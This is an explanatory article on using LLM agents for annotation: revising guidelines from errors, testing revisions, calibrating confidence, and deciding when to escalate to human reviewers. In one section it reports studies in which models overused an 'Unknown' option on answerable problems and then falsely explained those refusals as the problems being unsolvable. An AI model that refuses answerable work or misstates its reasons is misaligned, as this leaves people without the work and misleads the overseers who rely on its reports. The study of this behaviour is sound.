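The 2025 pilot by Kim and colleagues suggests that a person can still write better guideline revisions than a model, though it used only GPT-4o and based the revisions on five documents. Automatic revision raised F1 by only 0.04, to 0.50, while a human expert working from the model's error report reached 0.58. The expert's advantage was in assigning the right disease types. When any disease type counted as correct, automatic revision scored slightly higher, 0.73 to 0.71.

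In the pilot, F1 also fell sharply for phrases that name several diseases at once, such as "Saethre-Chotzen, Crouzon, and Pfeiffer syndromes". It was 0.42 with the original guidelines, 0.24 after automatic revision and 0.07 after the expert's revision. These phrases are rare, so the drop barely affected the overall score. A revision could worsen the forum's labels for threats, which are also rare, in the same way.

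### Gold labels are easier to learn from than live corrections

In both studies, the feedback came from the gold labels of finished datasets. The forum would have to learn from its reviewers, who make mistakes. In the earlier example of 1,000 reported comments, the reviewer labeled 48 as threats that the agent did not, and the agent was right about 32 of them. A loop that took the reviewer's labels as gold would treat those 32 correct answers as errors and write a rule to reverse them. The team therefore has to adjudicate the corrections before using them, or at least check a sample from the group it plans to work on.

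Gold labels also come without reasons, so the model has to guess why the annotators drew the line where they did. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) gets the reasons from an expert, who answers targeted questions about a label that readers have interpreted differently. A model then rewrites the definition, with instructions to base every criterion on what the expert said or clearly implied and to leave unresolved anything the answers don't settle. This takes more of the expert's time, but it keeps the model from setting the policy itself. On the forum, a model working from labels alone could turn three mislabelled wishes for brake failure into a general rule about wishing harm on people, and the owner might never notice that a program had made that decision.

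### Keeping the cases as well as the rules

Ke and colleagues' ANT-OR stores labelled cases and uses them to write rules. Three annotator agents label each item separately, then a fourth agent compares their reasoning and picks the final label. All four use the same model, but the system revises each agent's prompt separately. Training uses 200 items from each ANT-A dataset, and an answer again counts as correct if it matches at least two of the five human labels.

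Each agent has one pool of cases it labelled correctly and another of cases it got wrong. When an agent makes an error, the system finds two similar cases that the agent got right and asks the model how they differ from the error. In the billing task, for example, a payment to "Convenience Retail Store" had the title "Personal Transfer Receipt". Before any optimisation, the agents labelled it as a transfer between people, but the human annotators all chose "Daily Necessities". The guidelines define both categories but don't specify which applies when a shop's name points to one and the title to the other. ANT-OR labelled the payment correctly using a rule that gives priority to a merchant's name if the name indicates an industry.

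That rule took several attempts. In the original prompt, the rule was to classify by industry whenever the merchant's name contained an industry keyword. A later version added that a vague name, such as "company" or "group", with an ambiguous description should go under "Other". The final version combined the two. The system also merges new rules with similar old ones, counts the merges, and keeps only rules with a count of at least two. A rule based on a single odd payment should therefore never reach the agents.

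When an agent labels a new item, its prompt includes a few stored cases, two by default, and the rules that came from them. The system picks the cases with the highest scores:

score = similarity to the new item × *w*

The weight *w* starts at 1 for every case and changes each time the system uses that case. It rises by *α*(1 − *ρ*) if the agent's label turns out to be correct and falls by *αρ* if the label is wrong, where *ρ* is the system's current overall accuracy and *α* is the step size.

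If accuracy *ρ* is 80% and the step size *α* is 0.1, a case's weight rises by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 after a correct label and falls by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 after a wrong one. A case that accompanies correct labels 80% of the time has four gains for every loss, so its weight stays level on average (4 × 0.02 − 0.08 = 0). In general, the weight of a case that accompanies correct labels with frequency *q* changes by an average of *α*(*q* − *ρ*) per use, which is a gain of 0.01 at 90% and a loss of 0.02 at 60%. As the agents improve, *ρ* rises, so a case has to accompany correct labels more often to keep its weight.

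This formula is sensible, but a case's weight depends on how difficult the comments it is retrieved for are, as well as on how useful it is. Suppose "Someone should teach him a lesson" is a stored case on the forum, and the system retrieves it mostly for veiled threats. The agent might label 40% of those comments correctly without the case and 60% with it. Because 60% is still below the agent's overall accuracy of 80%, the case's weight drops by about 0.02 per use and reaches 0.5 after 25 uses. The system will then rank it below a less relevant case with a similarity of 0.6 and a weight of 1, even when its own similarity is 0.9. To avoid this, the forum could compare the accuracy with each case to the accuracy on comments of the same kind, or occasionally leave the case out and compare the results.

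ANT-OR also has to decide which agent to fix. If the final label is wrong, a model reads the item, the majority human label and each agent's output, then identifies which agents were at fault and why. One agent may have misread the guidelines, while the verifier may have picked a bad argument over a good one. The system rewrites only the prompts of the agents at fault, then runs all four agents again on the current batch of 20 items. It keeps the new prompts if the batch score improves and otherwise restores the old ones (rollback). The same underlying model labels the items and diagnoses the errors, so it may well fail to detect a misunderstanding that affects both tasks.

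### Where ANT-OR helped

Ke and colleagues tested the result on 1,000 further items per dataset, comparing it with the same four agents without optimisation and with SPO, an earlier prompt optimiser that they adapted to the same arrangement. The scores are percentages of correct labels.

| Task | No optimisation | SPO | ANT-OR | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical terms | 25.1 | 27.7 | 35.9 | 82.8 |
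| Disease privacy | 92.8 | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.9 |
| Billing categories | 84.6 | 90.5 | 92.6 | 94.7 |
| Social text | 60.4 | 59.0 | 65.0 | 76.8 |
| Image attribution | 58.4 | 80.0 | 86.4 | 94.1 |
| Image categories | 48.0 | 58.4 | 60.8 | 83.5 |
| Match of image and text | 88.4 | 85.0 | 89.0 | 96.9 |
| Average | 65.4 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 88.9 |

The average gain of more than 9 points over the unoptimised agents is much larger than any gain in the biomedical study, though ANT-OR also had far more labelled items to learn from. Showing the four agents similar labelled examples, without revising any prompts, raised the average to 68.3%, so about a third of the gain does not require writing rules.

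The gains are uneven. Image attribution accounts for a large part of the average, and SPO achieved most of that improvement too, which suggests that the starting prompt for that task had a basic fault that any optimiser could find. On disease privacy and on matching images with text, ANT-OR gained only six or seven items in 1,000. On medical terms it gained almost 11 points, but its F1 rose only from 74.8% to 76.1%. The human scores aren't quite comparable with the agents' scores, because a person's label needed support from only one other annotator, while an agent's label needed support from two.

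Ke and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time on the four text tasks, where the full system averaged 71.8%. The average fell to 68.1% without the mined rules. It fell to 69.5% when they removed the contrast between errors and similar correct cases, and also when they removed stored cases from the prompt at labelling time. The stored cases helped almost entirely on medical terms, where removing them cut accuracy from 35.9% to about 27%. On billing, accuracy rose from 92.6% to 93.5% without them. This difference makes sense because a rule can give priority to the merchant's name, but few rules could cover every way of writing a medical term, so copying a precedent is easier.

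ANT-OR also beat the unoptimised agents by nearly 8 points on items where at most two of the five humans agreed. Ke and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents learned rules for ambiguous items. But only two of the five people chose the "correct" label on these items, so the agents may partly have learned which minority answers are popular.

### When examples don't help

Stored cases worked on medical terms, but adding examples may not always be safe. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (Camporese, Massacci and Gong, 2026) used 263 comments from students who had looked for vulnerabilities in code. Four human annotators had recorded whether each comment had certain features, such as naming a variable or expressing uncertainty. The researchers removed one annotator's labels and asked a model to fill them in for nine features,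 then repeated this for each annotator with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max.

The researchers gave the models more help in stages and measured kappa against the human labels. With only the names of the features, average kappa was 0.37. Adding a definition and an example of each feature raised it to 0.42. Adding the other annotators' labelled comments lowered it to 0.35. Finally, they added pairs of similar comments with opposite labels and explained the difference, which brought average kappa back to 0.42, no higher than with definitions and examples alone.

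The average hides differences between models. Qwen3-Max improved with the other annotators' labels, while GPT-5 began marking every comment as naming a variable. The experiment shows that human-approved labels can make a particular model worse, and that a team has to test a model to find out whether they will help or hurt. It doesn't show that examples are harmful in general, because all four models had to fill in a spreadsheet for all nine features at once, which is harder than labelling one comment at a time.

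The explanations seem to have been the useful part. One pair contrasted "I think it had something to do with inv and debug", which names variables, with a student's remark about not being experienced with C. The label alone doesn't show whether "C" should count as a technical name, but the researchers' note made this clear by pointing out that "inv" and "debug" make no sense as ordinary English in the first remark. The forum should likewise include the reviewer's reason beside the label when it puts stored cases in the prompt.

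The best model, Qwen3-Max, reached a kappa of 0.61 with the final prompt, compared with 0.97 between the human annotators and their reviewers. The real gap is probably smaller, because the reviewers were checking existing labels, which makes it easy to agree.

### How revisions go wrong

A revised guideline can overfit, working on the cases it came from but failing on others. On the billing task, SPO got 98.5% of its training items right, against 96.5% for ANT-OR, but on new items it got 90.5% at best, against 92.6%, so a team that looked only at training scores would have picked the worse optimiser. On the forum, a model that sees three mislabelled comments about a referee might write a rule about referees, when the errors were in labelling comments that urge others to hurt someone. The biomedical loop guards against overfitting by requiring abstract wording, and ANT-OR does so by dropping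 rules that only one error supports.

**Conflicting rules.** Two sound rules can lead to opposite labels for the same comment. The forum counts calls for others to hurt a particular person as threats, but excludes talk about moves in a game. "Somebody break his ankles tonight" fits both rules, because basketball fans use "breaking ankles" for a dribble that makes a defender stumble. The guidelines need an order of priority, or the agent will choose a rule itself and may choose inconsistently. Another option is to limit where a rule applies. *RIZZ* (2026) describes an agent that keeps separate rules for different families of tasks, and argues that a rule should need evidence from several families before it applies to all of them. The forum could apply the rule about game moves only in the sports section until evidence from other sections supports using it there.

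**Growing prompts.** Every round of revision adds text to the prompt. The GPT-5 revision added a full section, with its own exceptions, to deal with seven missed mentions. The extra text costs little. If the forum adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) to the prompt for each of its 10,000 comments, the additional 10 million tokens cost $2.60 at the DeepSeek price that Ke and colleagues used. The bigger problem is that the people responsible for the guidelines can't spot a contradiction among 200 rules by reading through them in an afternoon.

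Having a model condense long guidelines can be worse than leaving them alone. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes an agent that carried out tasks in simulated apps and rewrote its own notes after each step. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no notes. This is one case on a task quite unlike annotation, but annotation guidelines are full of the small exceptions that a summary leaves out.

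Zhang and colleagues store the notes as separate entries to avoid full rewrites. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often the agent marked it helpful or harmful. The model proposes only additions and changes, ordinary code merges them, and a later step removes near-duplicates. Their benchmarks include one annotation task, labelling terms in financial documents using 139 types. They report an average gain of 8.6% over other methods on their finance tests. They also argue that models, unlike people, do better with long, detailed instructions than with short summaries. That may be true of strong models, but the Llama3-8B result and the security comments are reasons not to assume it.

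The biomedical loop is exposed to this problem because the model outputs the complete guidelines every time it adds a rule. Its instructions forbid it to omit or summarise anything. The forum's team could check this by comparing the old and new files line by line, and reject any revision that changes text unrelated to the new rule.

### Deciding whether to keep a revision

An acceptance test scores the agent before and after a revision and keeps the revision only if it helps. Suppose the agent labels 78 of 100 test comments correctly before a revision and 80 after it. The revision could have fixed two labels and broken none, or fixed eight and broken six. Only the labels that changed count as evidence. If a useless revision changed fourteen labels, each as likely to get better as worse, it would fix eight or more about 40% of the time. If it changed only two, it would fix both 25% of the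 time, so two fixes and no breaks are only slightly stronger evidence. Five fixes and no breaks would happen by luck only about 3% of the time.

Testing on more comments helps. If the same pattern held across 1,000 comments, with 80 labels fixed and 60 broken, a useless revision that changed 140 labels would do at least that well by chance only about 5% of the time. That evidence is still borderline, and it takes ten times as much human labelling.

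Repeated attempts make a lucky result more likely. If the team tries five useless revisions, each changing fourteen labels, there is a 92% chance that at least one will gain two points or more, and the team will keep that one. ANT-OR can make up to 180 such decisions per task, on batches of 20 where a single item is worth 5 points. Its gains on the separate test items show that the method works despite this, but some of the prompts it kept probably scored well by chance. Ke and colleagues left 300 items in each dataset unused, and these could have served as an independent check.

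The forum should therefore write its revisions from one set of comments, choose between them on a second set and score only the chosen revision on the reference set. *Between the Commits* (2026) follows the main part of this advice. A researcher refined a set of definitions by studying where two models disagreed, then excluded the 166 items involved and measured agreement between two models on the remaining 512. The kappa of 0.81 suggests that the definitions were clear, but it doesn't show that the labels were right.

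Overall scores are a poor test of a rule for rare cases. If one comment in 1,000 wishes for somebody's brakes to fail, a random set of 100 has only about a 10% chance of containing one, so even a good rule will usually appear to have no effect. The team should test the rule on new comments of that kind, together with near misses such as "My brakes failed on the way home". It can then use the general set to check whether the rule breaks anything else. If none of 300 randomly chosen correct labels changes, the rule probably breaks fewer than 1% of correct labels. The team should also check the results for each label separately, or it will miss a collapse like the one the 2025 pilot had with composite disease names.

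A revision that passes on one model needs another test when the forum switches to a new one. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) used a Llama model's errors to revise the definitions of labels for how politicians claim credit, then tested the revised definitions on a Gemma model. Gemma's average F1 across the labels rose from 0.700 to 0.717 on 172 documents, and each label's score moved in the same direction as it had for Llama. But the improvement was weaker than Llama's, and the study warns that a revision based on one model's errors can have effects peculiar to that model. Rules that fill a gap in the guidelines should carry over better than rules that work around one model's errors.

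*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) recommends revising guidelines until clearer instructions no longer resolve disagreements. It found that explicit classification rules improved agreement more than prompting techniques such as assigning the model a role, so the team should focus on the rules. If each new rule for veiled threats introduces as many labeling errors as it corrects, the team can stop editing and send the affected comments to a person, provided the agent can identify them.

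## How well agents recognise their own mistakes

An agent can send difficult cases to a person only if its output distinguishes them from easy ones. The output usually does this with a confidence score, a number that should be lower when the label is more likely to be wrong. Agents can produce these scores in several ways, and most of the scores are too high.

### Calibration and ranking

Confidence scores are well calibrated if, for example, labels given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group labels by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Perfectly calibrated scores have an ECE of 0.

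Ranking ability means that wrong labels get lower scores than correct ones, whatever the scores' actual values. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct label has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose the forum's agent labels 100 comments and gets 80 right. Here are three scores it might produce, treating each confidence value as its own group:

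| Score | Confidence given | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% for every label | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 99% for the 80 correct labels, 95% for the 20 wrong ones | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| C | 98% for 50 labels (49 correct), 62% for the other 50 (31 correct) | 0 | 0.78 |

If a reviewer has time for 20 comments, the forum can send the 20 with the lowest confidence, so only the order of the confidence scores matters. The reviewer finds all 20 errors with score B and about eight with score C. Score A doesn't order the comments, so the reviewer finds about four, the same as with a random pick.

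A cost threshold also requires confidence scores that match how often the labels are correct. Suppose a review costs $1, an accepted error costs $10, and the reviewer is always right. A review is then worthwhile when the chance of error is above 10%, so the forum reviews every label below 90% confidence. With score B, it reviews nothing and pays $200 for 20 errors. With score A, it reviews everything, which costs $100. With score C, it reviews 50 labels and accepts one error, for a total of $60.

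The team could easily repair score B by checking a sample of labels, finding that 95% means "wrong" on this scale, and converting the numbers without changing their order. No conversion can repair score A, because it gives good and bad labels the same number.

Real models can also have the same calibration error but differ in how well their confidence separates correct answers from mistakes. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, compared confidence scores from eleven open-weight models on five datasets, with tasks such as sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types. Gemma 4 31B, choosing among five phrases from "not at all confident" to "completely confident", had an ECE of 0.107 and an AUROC of 0.67. Qwen 3.5 9B, scored by its token probabilities, had the same ECE but an AUROC of 0.80.

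### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model for a confidence score from 0 to 100 along with the label. This works with any model and takes little extra compute, but models use very few of the available scores. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B used only eight different scores across a dataset of film-review sentences, and gave exactly 95% to more than half of the sentences. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of labels left the rest 97.9% accurate. Reaching 98% would require rejecting 39.7%, because there was no usable threshold in between.

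Models tend to overstate their confidence, especially small ones. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier tests in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Larger models can do much better. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested 19 LLMs on 18 labelling tasks. The best of them, one of Anthropic's Claude models, had a median expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.066.

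Stated confidence seems to contain some information that token probabilities lack. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examined a Gemma model's internal activity just after the model answered. That activity explained a further 38% of the variation in stated confidence after the researchers accounted for six measures based on token probabilities.

Merdjanovska and colleagues combined the confidence score a model writes with the probabilities it assigns to each digit. Suppose a model writes "95", with probabilities of 0.7 for 9 and 0.3 for 8 as the first digit. If the second digit is certain to be 5, the weighted average is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 + 5 = 92, which replaces 95 as the score. This method produced hundreds of distinct scores instead of eight, and the team could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of labels instead of 39.7%.

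### Token probabilities

An LLM writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose that for its first word, the forum's agent gives "threat" a probability of 0.30 and "not" 0.60, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other openings such as "Answer:". If we count only the two permitted labels, the agent's confidence in "not a threat" is 0.60 / 0.90, or 67%.

The program multiplies the probabilities of a label's tokens, so a longer label can score lower just because it has more tokens. Developers can correct for length or replace the labels with single letters. Cook and Song found that using letters preserved ranking ability but lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on average.

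In their comparison, token probabilities ranked labels better than stated confidence did. Averaged over nine of the models, AUROC was about 0.76 for the main token-probability methods and between 0.61 and 0.66 for stated confidence with full labels. Stated confidence was better calibrated. The five-phrase scale had an ECE of 0.15 when the model gave its label first, compared with 0.22 for multiplying the token probabilities. Since a team can often correct calibration with a small set of checked labels, token probabilities look like the better starting point.

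Many teams can't get token probabilities, however. None of the 19 LLM services that Ibrahim and Zaki used returned usable ones. Cook and Song tested models that gave a label without reasoning first. If an agent instead writes an argument for "threat" before giving the label, the probability of the word "threat" may mostly reflect that argument.

Merdjanovska and colleagues got a different result with Qwen3-32B on four datasets. AUROC was 0.66 for stated confidence and 0.62 for token probabilities. But token probabilities scored slightly higher, 0.723 to 0.713, on a measure that averages the accuracy of the remaining labels as a team rejects more of them. So the better signal depended on the measure, even within one experiment. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports the same problem and lists earlier studies that disagree. The forum's team would do best to compare the signals on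 its own checked comments, using a measure that matches how it plans to escalate.

Users should compare an agent's confidence with its accuracy separately for each labelling task. Ibrahim and Zaki mainly studied Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted label and writes no text. On the median task, labels that Jev gave with at least 90% confidence were right 81.5% of the time. But when it rated empathy in peer-support conversations, its confident labels were right 38% of the time, against a base rate of 37%. A user could not have detected this from the scores alone. If researchers drop low-confidence labels before an analysis, such errors can change their findings, as *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) shows for regression estimates.

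### Agreement among repeated answers or different models

A team can also run the same model several times with some randomness and use the share of answers that match the majority as the model's confidence. This worked poorly for labelling: Cook and Song took ten answers per item and got an AUROC of 0.57. Merdjanovska and colleagues got the same figure with four answers, at four times the cost of a single label.

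For example, suppose the agent gives "not a threat" a probability of 0.8 and "threat" 0.2. Cook and Song sampled ten answers at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them, so 0.8 becomes 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. All ten answers then agree in about 55% of cases, and the comment gets the same 100% score as if the agent had given "not a threat" a probability of 1.

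Repeating a question may help more when the model has to reason at length, since separate attempts can go wrong in different ways. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on hard science questions and found that agreement between repeated answers correlated with correctness at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence. The test used only 50 questions, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

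Asking a second model can reveal errors that the first repeats every time. Suppose two models each get 90 of 100 comments right. If their errors are independent, they disagree on about 18 comments, which include nine of the first model's ten errors. If they share five errors, they disagree on only ten comments, which include the first model's other five. The forum would accept the five shared errors because both models agree on them, so a second model is more useful when its errors differ more from the first's.

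### An explicit "I cannot label this"

The forum could give its agent a third answer, "cannot label", but a model may use it too often. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite logic problems to mark true or false. Adding the option "Unknown" cut average accuracy by about 20 points, to 59.5%, and the models chose it for 34.5% of the problems, although every problem had an answer. Adding a random word such as "Cerulean" instead had almost the same effect. The extra option made little difference on multiple-choice questions with four answers, so a two-label task like the forum's may be especially prone to this problem.

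When Ling and colleagues removed the option to decline and asked the declined questions again, the models got about 66% of them right. The researchers conclude that the models were often imitating the form of a refusal. The models seem to overuse refusals, but the refusals still contain information. The models were right about 91% of the time when they chose to answer, so the questions they declined were much harder for them than the rest. The forum could ask the agent for both a label and a separate flag for review, which would keep its best guess on the comments it flags.

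### Doubt about the text or about the rule

An agent may give "You'll get what's coming to you" a 60% confidence score because it can't tell whether the comment is a threat or a remark about karma. It may give "I hope his brakes fail on the way home" the same score because it can't find a rule about wishes. Reading the rest of the thread may clarify what the first comment means, but not which rule applies to the second.

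None of the usual scores separates doubt about the text from doubt about the rule. Cook and Song point out that doubt in classification comes more often from an ambiguous task than from missing knowledge, but their methods still produce a single number. The forum could instead ask the agent first to describe what the writer means and list any other plausible readings, then to name the rule that applies to each reading. The doubt is about the text if the readings lead to different labels, and about the rule if one reading has no clear rule.

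The team shouldn't simply ask the agent why it is unsure. Ling and colleagues asked their models whether they had declined a problem because they couldn't solve it or because nobody could. The models gave the second reason for at least 94.6% of the refusals, although they could often answer when declining was no longer an option. An agent that explains its doubts this way would tell the forum that the comments are ambiguous when the agent has misread them.

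An agent may misunderstand a rule without showing any uncertainty, as with the gaps that Co-DETECT misses. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites research showing that models can depart from a project's written definitions even when their labels look plausible.

### The Delft medical annotation study

Meijer's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *How can a human-in-the-loop feedback mechanism improve the accuracy and reliability* (2026), tested a full feedback loop and then examined the agent's uncertainty. The agent read discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay, and named the main diagnosis. The summaries came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care admissions. The gold label was the diagnosis the hospital listed first when billing.

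The loop has two agents, an Annotator and a PromptAgent, with a reviewer between them.

1. The Annotator reads a summary from which a program has removed the discharge diagnosis. It returns a diagnosis and a confidence from 0 to 100, or "none" if the text confirms no main diagnosis.
2. The reviewer compares the answer with the gold label, marks it right or wrong, chooses a failure type and writes a comment.
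3. The PromptAgent reads the errors, grouped by type, and proposes new or clearer instructions.
4. A person approves or rejects the changes, and the Annotator labels 50 new cases.

Meijer reviewed one series of rounds personally. In the others, an LLM "judge" took the reviewer's place. The Annotator, the PromptAgent and the judge all ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. There are six failure types:

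- **Missed entity:** the agent left out a diagnosis that the summary confirms.
- **Terminology gap:** it found the right condition but used a non-standard name.
- **Hallucination:** nothing in the summary supports the diagnosis.
- **Unsupported inference:** the diagnosis is more specific than the summary allows.
- **Symptom–diagnosis confusion:** the agent named a symptom, procedure or complication instead of the underlying condition.
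- **Ambiguous case:** the gold label itself is wrong, vague or a product of billing conventions.

The first five types lead to new instructions. Ambiguous cases go to a person for a data check, so that a doubtful gold label can't change the prompt.

Before any feedback, Meijer checked 100 answers by hand and found that 67% matched the first billed diagnosis (strict scoring) and 85% matched at least one diagnosis billed for that stay (lenient scoring). Strict scoring counts some sound medical answers as errors because hospitals order diagnoses partly by how insurers pay. Lenient scoring is too generous because the agent's task was to find the main diagnosis, and a stay has a median of 11 billed diagnoses. The agent's real accuracy is probably between 67% and 85%.

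In the human-reviewed rounds, Meijer marked 15 of 150 gold labels (10%) as ambiguous. The counts by round were seven, seven and one, so the rate is very uncertain. The judge marked at most two of the same cases as ambiguous in each round, perhaps because its prompt reserved that category for cases that were impossible to judge.

The main experiment compared the basic prompt with four additions: step-by-step reasoning, worked examples, a majority vote over three answers, and retrieval of similar past cases. Each version went through three rounds of 50 cases. Strict accuracy rose from 68% to 76% with the basic prompt and fell from 82% to 68% with retrieval. But every round used different cases, and Meijer puts the margin of error for a change between two rounds at about 17 points, so these trends don't show which method is best. The thesis suggests 300 cases per round to detect a difference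 of 5 points. The standard formula gives about 1,250 per round if the two rounds use different cases, so 300 would be enough only if both versions labelled the same cases and few answers changed.

Average lenient accuracy across the five versions was 88.4% in the first round and 88.0% in the third, while average strict accuracy fell from 74.4% to 71.6%. Meijer also notes that all five versions ended with lenient accuracy between 86% and 90%, and reads this as a gain in reliability, which the averages don't support. Versions that started low rose and versions that started high fell, as chance would produce if all five were about equally good.

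In the human-reviewed rounds, strict accuracy rose from 62% to 78%, but the third batch may have been easier. One correction shows how a written reason can help. The agent had answered "Cholangitis", an infection of the bile ducts, where the gold label was septicaemia, an infection of the blood. Meijer's comment explained that cholangitis could be the source of septicaemia, and the PromptAgent added a rule against naming a contributing cause. In the next round, the agent answered "Sepsis due to RLL pneumonia and UTI" for another patient with the same gold label. The agent had stated 95% confidence in "Cholangitis", even though it had applied the wrong idea of a main diagnosis to a real infection in the summary.

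### What the Delft agent's doubts were worth

The agent answered "none" in 63 of the 750 cases in the main experiment. The judge agreed with 25 of those answers and found a confirmed diagnosis in the other 38 summaries. Meijer concludes that the agent was wrong more often than right when it answered "none".

The "none" answers are still useful for deciding when to escalate. A reviewer who checked all 63 would have found 38 errors, a rate of 60%, compared with about 27% across the whole experiment. Those 63 answers made up 8% of the cases but contained nearly a fifth of the roughly 204 errors. The prompt defined "none" as the absence of a confirmed diagnosis, not as doubt, so the agent was making a claim about the summary that was often false. Anyone using such an agent should send these answers to a person instead of accepting them.

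Stated confidence was much less useful. The agent gave 88% of its answers a confidence of 90 or more, but only 74% of those were right, compared with about 73% of all answers, so high confidence was almost no help to a reviewer. The remaining answers must have been right about 64% of the time, so low confidence was only slightly informative. Reviewing the least confident tenth of answers (75 cases) found about 27 errors, or 13% of the total, while a random tenth would contain about 20. That difference could be due to chance.

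The gold labels may be part of the problem. The 74% seems to come from strict scoring, under which more than half of the "errors" matched another diagnosis billed for the same stay. An agent can't be expected to know when a hospital's billing order will differ from the medical one. Its confidence might have ranked real misreadings better than these results suggest.

The agent's overconfidence didn't shrink over the three rounds, and its confidence scores became no more useful for choosing cases. This makes sense because the feedback only changed the instructions for finding a diagnosis. Nobody told the agent that the answers it gave with 95% confidence were often wrong, or adjusted its scores to match its measured accuracy. A team that wants better confidence scores has to work on them separately from improving the labels.

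The study was also limited to one mid-size model and 50 cases per round, and Meijer is a computer scientist, not a clinician. The judge agreed with Meijer's strict verdicts on 92 of the 100 baseline cases, but nobody checked its choice of failure types. Still, Ibrahim and Zaki's larger test makes the poor scores less likely to be specific to one hospital task, because even Jev, which was better calibrated than 16 of their 19 LLMs, gave uninformative confidence scores on one task.

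### Updating the estimate during the task

All the scores so far describe a finished answer. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) proposes estimating the chance of success while a model is still writing. A small "junior" model starts the task and hands it to a larger "senior" model if the estimate drops too far.

The method uses Bayes' theorem. At each token, a program measures a sign of doubt, such as how widely the model's probabilities are spread over possible next tokens. From past runs with known results, it has learned how common each level of doubt is in successful and failed attempts. It then updates the odds of success:

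new odds = old odds × (frequency in successful runs / frequency in failed runs)

Suppose the junior model succeeds 60% of the time, so its odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. If the next sign is twice as common in failed runs, the odds fall to 0.75, or a 43% chance of success. A second such sign lowers it to 27%. This calculation assumes the signs are independent, which isn't true of neighbouring words. Shaikh recommends correcting the estimates against known results afterwards.

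The decision to hand over depends on the penalties. In Shaikh's simulation, a junior model can hand over to a senior model that is right 90% of the time. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.15 for handing over, so handing over has an average penalty of 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. If the junior model has a probability *b* of being right, keeping its answer has an average penalty of 1 − *b*, so at the end of the task it should hand over when *b* is below 0.75. Earlier in the task, the best threshold is much lower, between 0.02 and 0.08, because another token adds a penalty of only 0.002 and may settle the question.

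Shaikh also proves that bad estimates limit what any threshold can achieve. At the break-even point, the expected extra loss is at most the loss from an error times the average gap between the estimated and true chances of success. In the simulation, Shaikh made 30% of the failing attempts look like successes. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the junior model handed over 37% of its tasks instead of 47%, even though it needed more help.

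In the one small test with real models, Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters attempted 257 programming tasks, and automatic tests checked their answers. Alone, the small model solved 62.3% and the large one 80.9%. The AUROC of the running estimate rose from 0.51 near the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end, so earlier handovers relied on a less accurate estimate. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the small model handed 37% of the tasks to the large one, on average 29% of the way through its answer, and together they solved 74.7%. A system that waited for the small model to finish before deciding needed about 43% more tokens to do as well.

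That saving counts a token from the large model as equal to one from the small model, although the large model costs more to run. The test also used a simpler estimate than the one in the theory and left out the changing thresholds, so it is stronger evidence for keeping a running estimate than for the full method.

Shaikh's method escalates to a stronger model rather than a person, and much of its benefit comes from abandoning an answer early. The forum's agent writes only a word or two per comment, so stopping early would save few tokens, worth far less than a minute of a reviewer's time. The useful part for annotation is the estimate of success, which is learned from checked results instead of reported by the model. An agent that reasons at length before choosing a label could use the same signs of doubt to decide whether a person should see the result.

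## Choosing which cases to send to a human

The earlier calculation, with $1 reviews and $10 errors, assumed that the reviewer is always right. Reviewers make mistakes, and accounting for their mistakes changes which comments are worth sending to them.

### The cost of asking and the cost of not asking

Let *e* be the probability that the agent's label is wrong and *h* the probability that the reviewer's label would be wrong. A wrong label costs *L* and a review costs *R*. If the forum accepts the agent's label, it expects to lose *eL*. If it escalates, it pays *R* and still expects to lose *hL*. Escalation is worthwhile when

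*eL* > *R* + *hL*, which is the same as *e* > *h* + *R*/*L*

If a wrong label costs 10, a review costs 1 and the human errs 5% of the time, the threshold for review is an error probability of 0.05 + 1/10 = 0.15. The agent should therefore keep its own label on a comment if that label has a 12% chance of being wrong. The expected cost of keeping it is 1.2, while sending it to a human would cost 1.5 on average, including 0.5 for the human's own mistakes.

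C. K. Chow published the classic version of this rule in 1970, in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*. He studied machines that recognise patterns, such as printed characters, and that reject an item instead of guessing when the probability that their best guess is right falls below a fixed level. Chow proved that no other rule makes fewer errors at the same rate of rejection. His model gives every rejection the same penalty. On the forum that penalty is 1.5, and 1.5/10 again gives 0.15.

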